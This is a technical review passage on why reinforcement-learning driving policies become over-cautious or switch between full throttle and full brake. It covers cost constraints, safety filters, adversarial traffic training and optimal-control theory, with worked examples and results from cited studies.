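A single multiplier applies to the whole policy, so crashes in dense traffic also raise the weight on cost on an empty road. In principle this should not matter. In each situation s, the policy should prefer the action a with the highest value of

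Q_r(s, a) − λ × Q_c(s, a),

where Q_r is the reward it can expect from then on and Q_c the cost. On an empty road, a car that stays in its lane has an expected cost of zero at any reasonable speed, and zero times λ is zero however large λ has become.

But the policy has only a network's estimate of Q_c. In the previous section's example, discounted progress was worth 1 point at 10 m/s, so it is worth 2 points at 20 m/s. With λ = 1,000, the slower speed scores better if the network overestimates Q_c at 20 m/s by more than 0.001, which is equivalent to predicting one extra crash per thousand. With λ = 10,000, the threshold falls to 0.0001. Errors that small would be very hard to find by testing the network.

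An error in the risk estimate that is the same at every speed cancels out when the car compares speeds, so only errors that grow with speed slow it down. Such errors are plausible because driving faster in traffic really is riskier, and a network trained on few empty roads may predict the same increase in risk there. None of the driving studies in this section tested for this on an empty road.

Schmidt and colleagues measured how often their cost network raised false alarms in traffic. They counted an action as high-risk if its estimated cost exceeded a threshold, then checked whether a crash followed immediately. In the three city scenarios, 97% to 98% of the high-risk actions led to a crash. In a highway scenario called Highway-Drive, only 21% did. The measure is strict, because it counts an action that causes a crash two steps later as a false alarm. The car still crashed in 18% of its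 highway tests, so a network that overestimates risk in the wrong places can slow a car down without making it safer.

Cost estimates can also be too low. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) explain in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* that the training objective favours underestimates of cost. Training steers the policy towards actions with low estimated costs, and some of those estimates are low only because the network is wrong. Researchers therefore deliberately raise the estimates, for instance by training several cost networks and using an upper bound, or by averaging only the worst part of the predicted range. If they overcorrect, the car becomes too cautious.

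The amount of training on each piece of data can also affect how cautious a policy becomes. An earlier method, CAL, updated its networks 20 times for each new step of driving, in tasks with a continuous cost signal. Li, Kooij and Spaan report that with rare, all-or-nothing costs such as collisions, this many updates quickly made the policy over-conservative. They used one update per step instead, but give no figures for the difference.

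### Timeouts without added safety

The same paper has the clearest recent case of a constrained policy that gave up progress without becoming safer. Li, Kooij and Spaan trained cars in SMARTS, a traffic simulator, to overtake a slow vehicle on a two-lane highway and to turn left at junctions without traffic lights. The cars earned reward for distance covered and a bonus for arriving. The constraint allowed one crash per thousand drives (each crash counted as 10 against a limit of 0.01 per drive). Drives timed out after 60 seconds. They compared their own method, COX-Q, with four other constrained methods over 2,000 test drives per scenario.

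| Method | Overtaking: collisions | Overtaking: timeouts | T-junction: collisions | T-junction: timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPOPID | 331 | 0 | 195 | 0 |
| SACLag | 194 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| CAL | 186 | 1 | 36 | 17 |
| ORAC | 97 | 887 | 28 | 86 |
| COX-Q | 99 | 0 | 21 | 5 |

The ORAC car timed out in 44% of its overtaking drives and the COX-Q car never did, but they crashed almost equally often. Among the drives that did not time out, ORAC crashed in 8.7% and COX-Q in 5%. ORAC therefore made less progress without being safer, though the counts do not show whether it had stopped or was following the slow vehicle.

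Both methods had the same limit and missed it by a wide margin, so an unreachable limit cannot by itself explain the difference. Li, Kooij and Spaan built their version of ORAC on the same cost networks as COX-Q to isolate how the two methods explore, or choose new actions to try during training.

Suppose that accelerating would raise the expected reward, while braking and steering left equally would lower the expected cost. With actions written as (acceleration, steering), the rewarding direction is (1, 0) and the safer one is (−1, 1). If the safer direction has a weight of λ = 10, the sum is (1, 0) + 10 × (−1, 1) = (−9, 10), so the car mostly tries braking hard while steering. When the estimated cost is above the limit, COX-Q removes any part of the change that would lower the expected reward or raise the expected cost. That leaves (0, 10), or steering without braking. A car that explores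 this way is more likely to discover that it can go around the slow vehicle.

This explanation fits the results, but Li, Kooij and Spaan trained each method only once in SMARTS because training took so long. Learned policies can vary a lot between runs, so the figure of 887 may be partly due to bad luck.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, found that one constraint lowered the success rate and adding a second raised it above its original level. In MetaDrive, a simulator that assembles random road maps, an unconstrained car reached its destination in 71% of tests, with an average penalty of 15.3 per drive for collisions and leaving the lane. Constraining the total penalty reduced it to 2.6 but also reduced arrivals to 63%. With a different training algorithm, the same type of constraint reduced arrivals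 to 27%.

Hu and colleagues' own method added a second constraint, which requires the next few steps to pass a learned safety check. Arrivals rose to 91% and the cost fell to 1.3. They think the single constraint had made the car explore too little. They do not report how many failures were stalls, so over-caution is only one possible reason for the low arrival rates. Their printed training procedure changes the multipliers only after a violation, so the multipliers would never fall. If the code works the same way, a multiplier that only rises can still produce a good driver, perhaps because theirs started at just 0.1 and 0.5.

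### How a safety filter picks a command

A constraint shapes the policy during training, whereas a filter acts on each command just before the car carries it out. If the policy chooses from a short list, such as accelerate, brake or change lane, the filter can use action masking, which removes the unsafe options and leaves the policy to choose from the rest. For continuous commands, a filter can use projection, which replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. If the policy outputs an acceleration of 1.5 m/s² and the highest safe value is −0.5 m/s², the car brakes at 0.5 m/s².

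Both approaches require predicting where other road users will be. A simple filter assumes they will hold their current speed. The strictest filters compute every position those road users could reach and reject any command that might take the car into one of them. The further ahead such a filter predicts, the more of the road it rules out, much as in the freezing robot problem.

Filters with several rules are also biased towards braking. *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages* (Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah, 2021) describes a filter for following another car on a highway. One rule sets a minimum braking level from the time headway, which is the distance to the car in front divided by the following car's speed. The other sets a minimum from the time to collision. The following car then applies the greatest of these two minimums and the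 braking that the policy requested.

At a headway of 1.4 seconds and a time to collision of 2 seconds, the headway rule requires 30% of full braking and the time-to-collision rule requires 25%. If the policy's output is 10%, the car brakes at 30%, because it applies the highest of the three values. Adding a third rule could not lower that figure and might raise it. If five independent rules each triggered unnecessary braking 1% of the time, the car would brake unnecessarily almost 5% of the time.

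### Worst cases on top of worst cases

Shi, Smirnov and colleagues (2024), in *SECRM-2D*, give a formula for the speed at which a car can still stop safely if the vehicle in front brakes as hard as it can. At a steady speed v, it requires

gap ≥ v × r + v²/(2b) − u²/(2c) + 2 m,

where r is the ego vehicle's reaction time, b its braking rate, u the leader's speed and c the leader's braking rate. The last term keeps the cars 2 metres apart once they have stopped.

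Suppose the lead car is 40 metres ahead and travelling at 72 km/h. Each row of this table adds one assumption to those in the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|
| Both cars brake at 8 m/s² and the ego vehicle reacts in 0.1 s | 111 km/h |
| The ego vehicle can brake at only 6 m/s² | 97 km/h |
| It needs a full second to react | 80 km/h |
| The gap may be 5 m shorter than measured | 76 km/h |
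| The leader may stop instantly | 53 km/h |

The final speed is lower than the leader's, so the ego vehicle has to drop back until the gap is about 60 metres. Each assumption is defensible, since roads get wet, computers lag and a leader can hit something solid. But if each of the four added assumptions held independently in one emergency out of ten, all four would hold together in only one out of ten thousand, yet the car drives more slowly on every drive to allow for that combination.

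Shi and colleagues make much weaker assumptions than those in the bottom row. They assume that the lead vehicle may brake fully and that the ego vehicle brakes no better than the lead vehicle. When no vehicle is ahead, they treat the gap as infinite, so only the speed limit applies and the filter adds no caution.

A stricter filter could also assume that there is a stopped vehicle just beyond sensor range. With a range of 50 metres, braking at 6 m/s² and a one-second reaction time, the car could then drive no faster than 67 km/h. If its sensors actually reach 100 metres, the same calculation allows 104 km/h, so a filter still set for 50 metres makes the car needlessly slow.

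### Looser limits when the risk is low

A car's speed also depends on how quickly its safety filter tries to restore a safe gap. *A Safe Self-evolution Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines the safe distance in metres as the speed in km/h, which is a headway of 3.6 seconds. If the gap is too short, the filter calculates the acceleration needed to restore it within an adjustment time T. Suppose two cars are driving at 12 m/s, 40 metres apart. The safe distance is 43.2 metres, so the gap is 3.2 metres too short. The formula gives braking of 6.4 m/s² with T = 1 second, but only 0.4 m/s² with T = 4 seconds.

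Yang and colleagues used a learned risk score to set T, from 4 seconds when the risk is low down to half a second when it is high. They compared this with fixed values of 1, 3, 5 and 7 seconds in dense simulated traffic. After training, none of the cars with filters crashed. Cars with a fixed T averaged between 11.94 and 12.47 m/s, and the car with an adjustable T averaged 12.66 m/s. The car without a filter averaged 13.10 m/s but crashed in 27.5% of tests.

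By these measures, the fixed filters slowed the car by 0.2 to 0.7 m/s without making it safer. The differences are small, and Yang and colleagues do not report how much the results varied between training runs. They do show that a filter can be stricter than necessary even when the car needs one.

Li, Yuan and colleagues tested a constraint and a filter together, so we can see how much delay each one added. Their simulated car had to join a highway from a ramp. The constraint limited a risk score that covered predicted collisions and failed merges. The filter simulated each manoeuvre a few steps ahead and, if it predicted trouble, usually slowed the car down. In a final version, they improved the estimates of future reward and risk by using several steps of observed outcomes before relying on the network's prediction.

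| Version | Merge time, dense traffic | Merge time, light traffic | Average cost, dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint or filter | 11.59 s | 10.82 s | 0.44 |
| With constraint | 12.08 s | 10.99 s | 0.23 |
| With constraint and filter | 12.33 s | 11.02 s | 0.02 |
| The same, with better estimates | 11.87 s | 10.96 s | 0.02 |

In dense traffic, the constraint and the filter together added a delay of 0.74 seconds and removed nearly all of the measured risk. With both unchanged, better estimates then cut the delay by 0.46 seconds without raising the measured risk, so more than half of the delay had been unnecessary. This supports the idea that estimation errors cause some over-caution, although the reward estimates also improved. In light traffic the total delay was only 0.2 seconds, as one would expect if these methods mostly slow a car when other vehicles are close.

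Li, Yuan and colleagues also tried cost limits from 0.1 down to 0.001. The stricter limits slowed training but hardly changed the average reward, so a tight limit does not necessarily make a car overly cautious.

### Learning behind a filter

A policy trained behind a safety filter gets no data on what its rejected commands would have done. If the filter's corrections carry no penalty, training doesn't discourage dangerous commands, and the policy may come to depend on the filter. If each correction carries a penalty, the policy can learn to stay well away from the filter's boundary, which adds a second safety margin to the one already built in. A filter can also cause rapid switching between throttle and brake at that boundary.

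Yang and colleagues' results provide some evidence of dependence on the filters. After training, the filters still intervened 2.2% to 3.3% of the time, despite a 5-point penalty whenever the system detected a risk. That is about once every three to five seconds if the corrections were evenly spread. They did not test the trained cars with the filters off, so it is unclear how many corrections prevented a crash.

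Kuutti and colleagues tested whether a car trained with a safety filter could drive safely without it, and their results are the strongest evidence in favour of filters among these studies. During training, the car without a filter crashed 30 times, while the car with one never crashed. Each car then followed another vehicle for ten hours of simulated highway driving with no filter. Neither crashed, and both kept an average headway of 2.015 seconds, so training with the filter had not made the car depend on it or keep a longer headway on average.

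The filter-trained car's shortest headway was 1.69 seconds, compared with 1.53 seconds for the other car. The filter had started braking at 1.6 seconds and each breach had brought a small penalty, so the car may have learned to stay just outside that limit. If so, it kept the extra margin only when it was closest to the vehicle in front.

The benefit was much larger for a deliberately weaker network, which crashed in all 120 tests when trained without a filter and in none when trained with one. A filter may even prevent some over-caution, because a policy that rarely crashes early in training receives few of the penalties that can teach it to stay parked. Kuutti and colleagues did not test that idea. Their reward was also highest at a headway of exactly 2 seconds, so a car that followed at a longer headway would have received less reward, and there was always a vehicle ahead to follow.

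## Why can training against hostile traffic spoil driving in ordinary traffic?

Adversarial training makes the other vehicles behave in whatever way is most likely to make the policy crash, whereas penalties, constraints and filters change the car's rewards or the commands it may use. Researchers use adversarial training because dangerous situations are rare in recorded traffic, so a policy could train for a long time and meet few of them. The method often makes cars safer, but it can also teach a car to treat every vehicle as if it were trying to cause a crash.

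### Driver against adversary

Adversarial training is a game between two players. One is the driving policy π. The other is an adversary ψ, which controls one or more of the surrounding vehicles. If J(π, ψ) is the driver's expected return in the traffic that the adversary creates, the goal is

max over π of min over ψ of J(π, ψ).

In practice, the adversary and the driver take turns learning. The adversary learns behaviour that lowers the current driver's return, the driver learns to cope with it, and the adversary then learns to exploit another weakness. The driver's return in any milder traffic the adversary could have created is at least as high as in the worst case. This guarantees little about ordinary traffic, because a policy that makes little progress anywhere can still satisfy it.

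Suppose a car earns 10 points more per drive by keeping up with the vehicle ahead than by hanging far back. Behind a hostile leader, a car that keeps up crashes half the time and loses 100 points per crash. If 90% of training drives have a hostile leader, keeping up loses an average of 45 points to crashes and gains 10, so hanging back scores better. If one leader in 10,000 is hostile, keeping up loses an average of only 0.005 points and still gains 10. A policy that recognised hostile leaders could choose the better option in both settings, but a vehicle that is about to brake hard may look like any other until it brakes. The policy then keeps hanging back in ordinary traffic, as it learned to do in training.

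A car that can learn to handle hostile traffic may do better by keeping up, even in training. If better braking cuts the crash rate behind a hostile lead car from 50% to 5%, keeping up loses only 4.5 points on the training drives, less than the reward for staying close. Hanging back is best when better driving can't make up for a shorter gap, or when training doesn't reward staying close.

A policy can also get worse in ordinary traffic through what machine-learning researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The policy uses the same network weights in every situation, so an update that helps against an adversary can also change how the car drives behind a normal driver. If training includes only hostile traffic, it won't correct this change. The change can make the car either more cautious or more dangerous.

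### The car that fell half a kilometre behind

*ARC* (Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, 2021) reports both failures in one experiment. The same University of Surrey researchers had tested a follower car with and without a safety filter, and here too the car followed another vehicle on a simulated highway. Its network received the car's speed, the speed difference between the two vehicles and the time headway, and output a single number for throttle or brake. It had learned by imitating the simulator's built-in driver, which aims for a headway of 2 seconds.

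The adversary drove the lead car. Its reward at each step was 1 divided by the follower's headway in seconds, capped at 100, so it earned 0.5 points at a headway of 2 seconds and far more just before a collision. Kuutti and colleagues limited its speed to between 12 and 30 m/s and its braking to 6 m/s² so that a competent follower could always avoid a crash.

The follower had no reward of its own. Its training maximised the adversary's loss, which in effect meant keeping the adversary's reward low. That reward shrinks with every extra second of headway, so the follower could always do better by dropping further back, even when a crash was already impossible. At a headway of 21 seconds, the adversary's reward is less than 0.05 points per step.

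Kuutti and colleagues then tested each finished follower in two ways. The first test used ordinary highway driving like that in the imitation data. In the second, they trained five new adversaries against the follower for 2,500 episodes each and counted the collisions. The headways and gaps below come from the ordinary test, and the last column is an average over the new adversaries.

| Follower | Mean headway | Mean gap | Collisions, ordinary test | Collisions, new adversaries |
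|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 1.99 s | 57 m | 0 | 800 |
| One fixed adversary | 21.08 s | 585 m | 0 | 0 |
| One fixed adversary, distillation loss | 3.30 s | 82 m | 55 | 2,490 |
| One learning adversary, distillation loss | 2.02 s | 60 m | 0 | 1,150 |
| 5 learning adversaries, distillation loss | 1.99 s | 57 m | 0 | 456 |
| 25 learning adversaries, distillation loss | 1.99 s | 57 m | 0 | 78 |
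| 50 learning adversaries, distillation loss | 1.99 s | 57 m | 0 | 320 |

The follower in the second row trained against a single adversary that no longer changed, and nothing in its training kept it close to its earlier behaviour. In ordinary traffic it barely followed at all, and its average gap grew tenfold. The original car had not crashed there either, so the extra distance prevented no collisions in that test.

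The follower needed much less distance than that to cope with the adversary's braking. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s and the leader brakes at 6 m/s² down to 12 m/s. On the most slippery road in the study, with a friction coefficient of 0.4, the follower can brake at about 3.9 m/s². If it reacts within half a second, it needs a gap of about 23 metres, or a headway of 0.8 seconds. The original car normally kept more than twice that gap and still crashed in about a third of the adversarial episodes, probably more because it braked poorly than because it had too little space.

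A test that records only speed can easily miss this kind of over-caution. Dividing the mean gap by the mean headway suggests that both the original car and the timid one drove at roughly 100 km/h. The timid car averaged 2.1 m/s less than the car ahead, a difference of only about 7%, but at that rate a car falls another 128 metres behind every minute. The next vehicle was more than half a kilometre away, so the road ahead was nearly empty, and a competent driver would have closed the gap.

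The timid car is the only one in the table with no collisions in either test, and its smallest gap in ordinary traffic was 50 metres, compared with 24 for the original. A team that ranked these policies by collisions, or by how close they came to one, would have chosen the car that hardly follows and missed the problem. The best alternative, trained against 25 adversaries, still crashed 78 times in the adversarial test, so the timid car's distance did add some safety against attackers. It added none that the test could measure in ordinary traffic.

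### Tying the car to its old behaviour

The distillation loss penalises the follower for departing from what it did before adversarial training. At each step, Kuutti and colleagues gave the original network the same observation and compared its command with the new one. The follower then minimised

−L_A + w × |a_new − a_old|,

where L_A is the adversary's loss, a_new and a_old are the two commands, and w is a fixed weight. If the original car would have held its speed and the new one brakes, the follower pays for the difference. It should therefore change its behaviour only where the change helps enough against the adversary, and a general habit of dropping back becomes expensive.

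Training with this loss against one fixed adversary cut the car's mean headway from 21 seconds to 3.3, but the car then crashed 55 times in ordinary traffic and in nearly every episode against new adversaries. Kuutti and colleagues blame overfitting, meaning that the car had learned to counter the habits of one particular adversary. A new adversary typically needed three episodes to cause its first crash with this car, compared with 245 with the original car.

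The distillation loss may have failed to prevent this because it compares the two networks only in situations that come up during training. An opponent that never changes produces a narrow range of situations, and outside that range the loss does not stop the new network from diverging from the other one. The loss also kept the new network from staying far back, which had protected the earlier version despite its lack of skill. Kuutti and colleagues did not test this explanation.

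Letting the adversary learn alongside the follower restored normal driving, with a headway of 2.02 seconds and no crashes in the ordinary test. But it did not make the car robust, since new adversaries caused more collisions than they had with the original car. Robustness required training against several adversaries at once, each in its own copy of the simulation and able to learn a different strategy. With 25 adversaries, collisions fell by 90% from the original level and the headway was 1.99 seconds. With 50, collisions rose again, perhaps because the adversaries had to share 2,500 episodes, leaving about 50 for each instead of 100.

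Kuutti and colleagues did not train against 25 adversaries without the distillation loss, so we can't tell from the study whether variety alone would have prevented the over-caution. The one direct comparison, which used a fixed adversary, suggests that the distillation loss was mostly what prevented it and that the variety provided the skill. The loss also depends on starting with a policy that drives well, because it would have preserved the slow driving of a policy that already crawled.

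### Speed after training with realistic attackers

Training against hostile traffic can slow a car down considerably, even when its reward includes progress, which should make it less inclined to drop back. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of training traffic built from short recordings of real roads. The cars earned reward for moving along the route and for arriving, and lost it for crashing or leaving the road.

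One group of cars trained only on the recordings. A second trained against a rule-based adversary, which changes another vehicle's path so that it cuts across or blocks the route of the car being trained. A third trained with CAT, a 2023 method that uses a traffic-prediction network to generate 32 possible paths for a nearby vehicle, then picks the one most likely to cause a collision. Nie and colleagues say CAT sometimes selects physically implausible behaviour, such as a vehicle spinning in place.

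The fourth group trained with their own method, SAGE. They fine-tuned the prediction network twice, once mainly for aggression and once mainly for realism, and both times ranked every path that broke the map's limits below every path that stayed within them. Averaging the two networks' weights in different proportions gives an adversary of any desired intensity. Training began with a mild adversary on 10% of drives. The adversary gradually became aggressive, and the share of hostile drives reached 90% by the halfway point.

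All four groups then drove in 70 unaltered recordings that they had not trained on.

| Training traffic | Average speed | Route completion | Collision rate | Crashes and road departures per drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 9.03 m/s | 72% | 23% | 0.50 |
| Rule-based adversary | 6.00 m/s | 63% | 13% | 0.52 |
| CAT | 7.21 m/s | 67% | 18% | 0.50 |
| SAGE | 9.27 m/s | 77% | 16% | 0.48 |

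Cars trained against the rule-based adversary drove a third slower than cars trained without an adversary. They collided least, but their combined total of crashes and road departures was no lower than any other group's, so they must have left the road more often. They averaged 5.99 m/s in SAGE's hostile traffic and 6.00 m/s in ordinary traffic, so they were not slowing down in response to danger.

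Cars trained with CAT were also about 20% slower than cars trained on recordings alone. The SAGE cars were faster than the CAT cars and did slightly better on every other measure in the table, so the CAT cars are inside the safety-performance frontier. The speed difference is large compared with the variation between training runs, but the collision difference is not, since two percentage points in 70 test scenes is one or two crashes.

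The result is good evidence that a car can train in mostly hostile traffic and still drive at normal speed in ordinary traffic. It doesn't show which part of SAGE is responsible. Nie and colleagues credit the gradual build-up, but they also changed the adversary's realism and did not train SAGE cars without the build-up.

### Attacks with a way out

If a collision is unavoidable, braking, swerving and accelerating all end in the same penalty, so the policy cannot learn which is best. It can still learn that being near other vehicles leads to penalties. *From Attacks to Curricula* argues that such unsolvable scenes push policies towards over-caution, and describes a method, AlignADV, for removing them.

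AlignADV tests each candidate attack on an expert driver that follows hand-written rules and is given every other vehicle's future path. An attack counts as solvable if the expert covers at least 85% of the route without a collision. AlignADV then fine-tunes the traffic generator on pairs of attacks, one solvable and one not, to make it produce solvable attacks more often. This reduced the share of unsolvable attacks from 3.95% to 0.13%. The attacks remained dangerous, with the shortest time to collision averaging 0.58 seconds.

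Unsolvable attacks probably made up more than four per cent of those the cars met in training, because training picks the attacks most likely to cause a collision. Replacing CAT's attacks with solvable ones cut the crash rate in ordinary traffic from 16.0% to 14.8% and raised route completion from 75.7% to 77.8%, but the change in crashes is smaller than the variation between training runs.

AlignADV's curriculum, the rule for choosing which scenes to practise, made a larger difference. A second network predicts how likely the current policy is to succeed in each scene, and training favours scenes where failure is likely. With this curriculum, the crash rate fell to 11.8% and completion rose to 79.3%. These results fit the claim that unsolvable attacks cause over-caution, but the paper gives no speeds, so it did not measure over-caution directly.

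### An adversary that gains when the car stalls

ARC's adversary lost points whenever the follower dropped back, so the follower could win by dropping back. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) removes this mismatch with a method called ADV-0, whose adversary tries to lower the driver's total return, including progress and comfort. Making a car stall at a junction therefore counts as a success for the adversary even if nobody hits the car, and the paper shows attacks that do this.

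The adversary draws several plausible paths for a nearby vehicle and estimates the return J that the driver would get against each. It then picks a path with probability proportional to

(probability of the path in normal traffic) × exp(−J/τ).

The first factor keeps the attack believable. The temperature τ controls how strongly the adversary favours harmful paths, and a value of 0.1 worked best. Near zero, the adversary always picks the most harmful path, and the trained policies performed worse, probably because the attacks overwhelmed them early on. At τ = 5, the attacks were almost random, and the policies learned little from them. As the driver improves, the adversary also retrains on pairs of its own attacks, learning to prefer the one in each pair that leaves the driver with less reward.

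Averaged over six reinforcement learning algorithms, training with ADV-0 raised route completion in ordinary recorded traffic to 74.2%, from 69.2% for cars trained without an adversary. Crashes fell from 20.9% to 15.9%. Two planners that had learned by imitation also crashed less and completed more of their routes after ADV-0 was applied to them, but their safety came at the expense of some efficiency, according to the paper.

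### Higher completion does not prove normal speed

Three of these papers each compare a new method with CAT and with training on recordings alone. Their results in ordinary traffic agree about the new methods but not about CAT.

| Study | Completion: recordings only, CAT, new method | Collisions: recordings only, CAT, new method | Speed in the main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | 72%, 67%, 77% | 23%, 18%, 16% | Yes |
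| *From Attacks to Curricula* | 74%, 76%, 79% | 19%, 16%, 12% | No |
| *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* | 69%, 72%, 74% | 21%, 18%, 16% | No |

The two papers that don't report speeds found that CAT improved completion, whereas Nie and colleagues found that it made completion worse. This disagreement is surprising because the papers come from overlapping teams that used the same simulator and the same source of recordings. It also makes CAT's effect on ordinary driving less certain than it would seem from the drop to 7.21 m/s alone.

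Route completion can't be used to measure speed, because crashes also cut routes short. Suppose a fast car crashes halfway on 20% of its drives and finishes the rest. Its average completion is 90%. A slower car that never crashes scores higher even if it runs out of time after covering 92% of each route. Training can therefore raise completion and reduce crashes while making a car drive more slowly. Only the study by Nie and colleagues rules this out for its own method.

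The tests are also too short to show how far behind a slow car eventually falls. The scenes used by Nie and colleagues and for AlignADV last nine seconds. In that time, a car driving 2.1 m/s too slowly, like the timid follower in ARC, would lose only 19 metres.

*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also reports speeds, for an unrelated method with the same name, SAGE (SAGE-RL in the driving tests). The method trains the car in hostile versions of recorded traffic and hands control to an expert policy whenever the predicted risk exceeds a threshold. The car then learns from what the expert did.

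In 100 ordinary test scenes, SAGE-RL averaged 8.79 m/s and collided in 8.8% of drives, while a standard reinforcement learning algorithm averaged 9.26 m/s and collided in 21.2%. SAGE-RL was 5% slower but had less than half as many collisions. Its average acceleration was also lower, at 1.01 m/s² compared with 1.41, so its extra caution did not make the ride rougher. Hu and colleagues do not isolate the effect of hostile traffic, because the expert's takeovers and a penalty on predicted risk also shaped the policy.

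## Why do learned controllers alternate between full throttle and full brake?

A car that alternates between full throttle and full brake can keep the right average speed, unlike one that drives too slowly or stays too far back.

Optimal control theory, the mathematics of choosing commands over time, explains why an extreme command can be the best one, but not why a car on an open road would keep switching between extremes. The switching must therefore come from how engineers build and train the policy.

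### Why the best command can be an extreme

Treat the car as a point mass with position x and speed v, and let the command a be its acceleration:

dx/dt = v, dv/dt = a, with a between −4 and 4 m/s².

The goal is to maximise the total over time of r(x, v) − c(a), where r is the reward for the car's position and speed and c is a cost on the command itself. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, analyse problems of this kind with Pontryagin's maximum principle, a standard theorem of optimal control. For the point-mass car, the theorem uses a quantity called the Hamiltonian:

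H = r(x, v) − c(a) + p_x × v + p_v × a.

The numbers p_x and p_v, called costates, measure how much more reward the car would collect from now on if it were one metre further along or 1 m/s faster. According to the theorem, the best command at every moment is the one that makes H largest.

If the objective doesn't penalize the command a, then a appears only in the term p_v × a. This term is linear in a, so its maximum is at one end of the allowed range. The best command is therefore full throttle when extra speed is valuable (p_v > 0) and full brake when it is harmful (p_v < 0).

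With an absolute-value penalty on the command, c = k|a|, the car should use full throttle if p_v, the value of extra speed, is above k, full brake if it is below −k, and no command in between. With a quadratic penalty, c = ka², H has a rounded peak at a = p_v/(2k), so the best command is proportional to p_v until it reaches the limit. This table uses k = 1 for the absolute-value penalty and k = 0.25 for the quadratic one.

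| Value of extra speed, p_v | Best command, no cost | Absolute-value cost | Quadratic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 4 m/s² |
| 1.5 | 4 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| 0.5 | 4 m/s² | 0 | 1 m/s² |
| 0 | undetermined | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −4 m/s² | 0 | −1 m/s² |
| −3 | −4 m/s² | −4 m/s² | −4 m/s² |

### An empty road calls for one change of command

Suppose the road is empty and the reward is −(v − v*)², where v* is the target speed. Position doesn't affect this reward, so p_x is zero, and the theorem gives the rate at which p_v changes:

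dp_v/dt = 2(v − v*).

While the car is below its target speed v*, p_v is positive and the best command is full throttle. As the car speeds up, p_v falls, and it reaches zero when the car reaches v*. From then on, H no longer depends on the command, which is the undetermined case in the table.

The command is still determined while p_v stays at zero. The rate of change of p_v must then also be zero, so v must stay at v* and the acceleration must be zero. Control engineers call such a stretch a singular arc. A car that starts from rest with a target of 20 m/s should accelerate at its maximum rate for five seconds and then hold its speed, with just enough throttle to offset drag.

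On an empty road, the ideal controller therefore changes its command only once, even when there is no penalty on commands. Adding a quadratic penalty just makes that change gradual. With k = 1, the best acceleration in m/s² equals the remaining gap to the target speed in m/s, so the car uses full throttle until it is 4 m/s below the target and then eases off.

In theory, endless switching arises only if the controller cannot output zero. It can then approximate zero by alternating between full throttle and full brake, but Seyde and colleagues note that matching zero exactly may require infinitely many switches in a finite time, which is called chattering. A simulated car can switch at most once per time step, so its speed keeps rising and falling slightly.

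### A ripple that speed measurements miss

A car that alternates between +4 and −4 m/s² every 0.1 seconds around a target of 20 m/s only varies in speed between 19.8 and 20.2 m/s, and it stays within about a centimetre of where a car driving at a constant 20 m/s would be. But its acceleration changes by 8 m/s² at every step, which is a jerk of 80 m/s³. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) treats 1.5 m/s³ as comfortable.

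Training can fail to correct the ripple as easily as a speed test can fail to detect it. Under the squared speed penalty used by Makantasis and colleagues, being 0.2 m/s off target loses 0.02 points per step, a twenty-fifth of the penalty for driving steadily 1 m/s too slowly.

### What keeps the car switching

The simplest cause is a coarse set of commands. A policy that can choose only between +4 and −4 m/s² has to alternate to hold any speed. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) gives the example of a quadrotor that jumps repeatedly between maximum and minimum thrust when it is on the centre line of a narrow gate. The paper adds a midpoint command as a remedy.

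A midpoint between full brake and full throttle helps a car less, because drag slows the car when it coasts. If drag slows it by 0.3 m/s², a car that can choose only −4, 0 or +4 m/s² has to coast and apply full throttle for about one step in 13 to hold its speed. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the passengers feel a jolt about every 1.3 seconds.

Even a policy that can output small commands may not have learned to use them. Many algorithms train a value network to predict the return of each command, then move the policy towards the commands with the highest predictions. Near the target speed, a single 0.1-second command makes almost no difference to the return, so small errors in the network determine which command looks best. These errors can make the predicted return rise slightly with throttle, so that full throttle looks best, and then fall with throttle at the next step, so that full brake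 does. *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods* (2026) also attributes the problem to an unstable slope of the value network, and smooths that network instead of the policy.

The way a policy produces its commands may also make extreme commands hard to unlearn. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used training algorithm, passes the network's output through the tanh function to keep each command a between −1 and 1. This multiplies the learning signal by 1 − a², which is 0.19 at a command of 0.9 and 0.02 at 0.99. In *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC*, Shamass (2026) tested whether the weak signal stops policies from reaching the extremes and found that it did not. The weak signal should also slow a policy's return from an extreme it reached early in training, but Shamass did not test this.

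Delay makes the car's speed swing further above and below the target. If a policy commands +4 m/s² below the target speed and −4 m/s² above it, and each command takes effect 0.2 seconds late, the car keeps accelerating for 0.2 seconds after it passes the target and overshoots by 0.8 m/s. It then brakes and undershoots by the same amount, and the cycle repeats every 0.8 seconds.

Measurement noise disrupts a policy's commands most when the policy reacts strongly to small changes in what it measures. If the command changes by 20 m/s² for each 1 m/s of speed, a measurement error of 0.1 m/s changes the command by 2 m/s². In *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of noise on a simulated hopping robot by adding errors of up to half of each measurement's normal variation. The score for high-frequency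 changes in the commands, where lower is smoother, rose by two thirds for policies trained with either PPO or SAC.

An abrupt limit can also cause switching. If a policy outputs full throttle up to 80 km/h and a safety filter applies full braking above that speed, the car will switch rapidly between the two around 80 km/h, even on an empty road. A filter that gradually reduced the permitted acceleration as the car approached the limit would let it settle at a steady speed.

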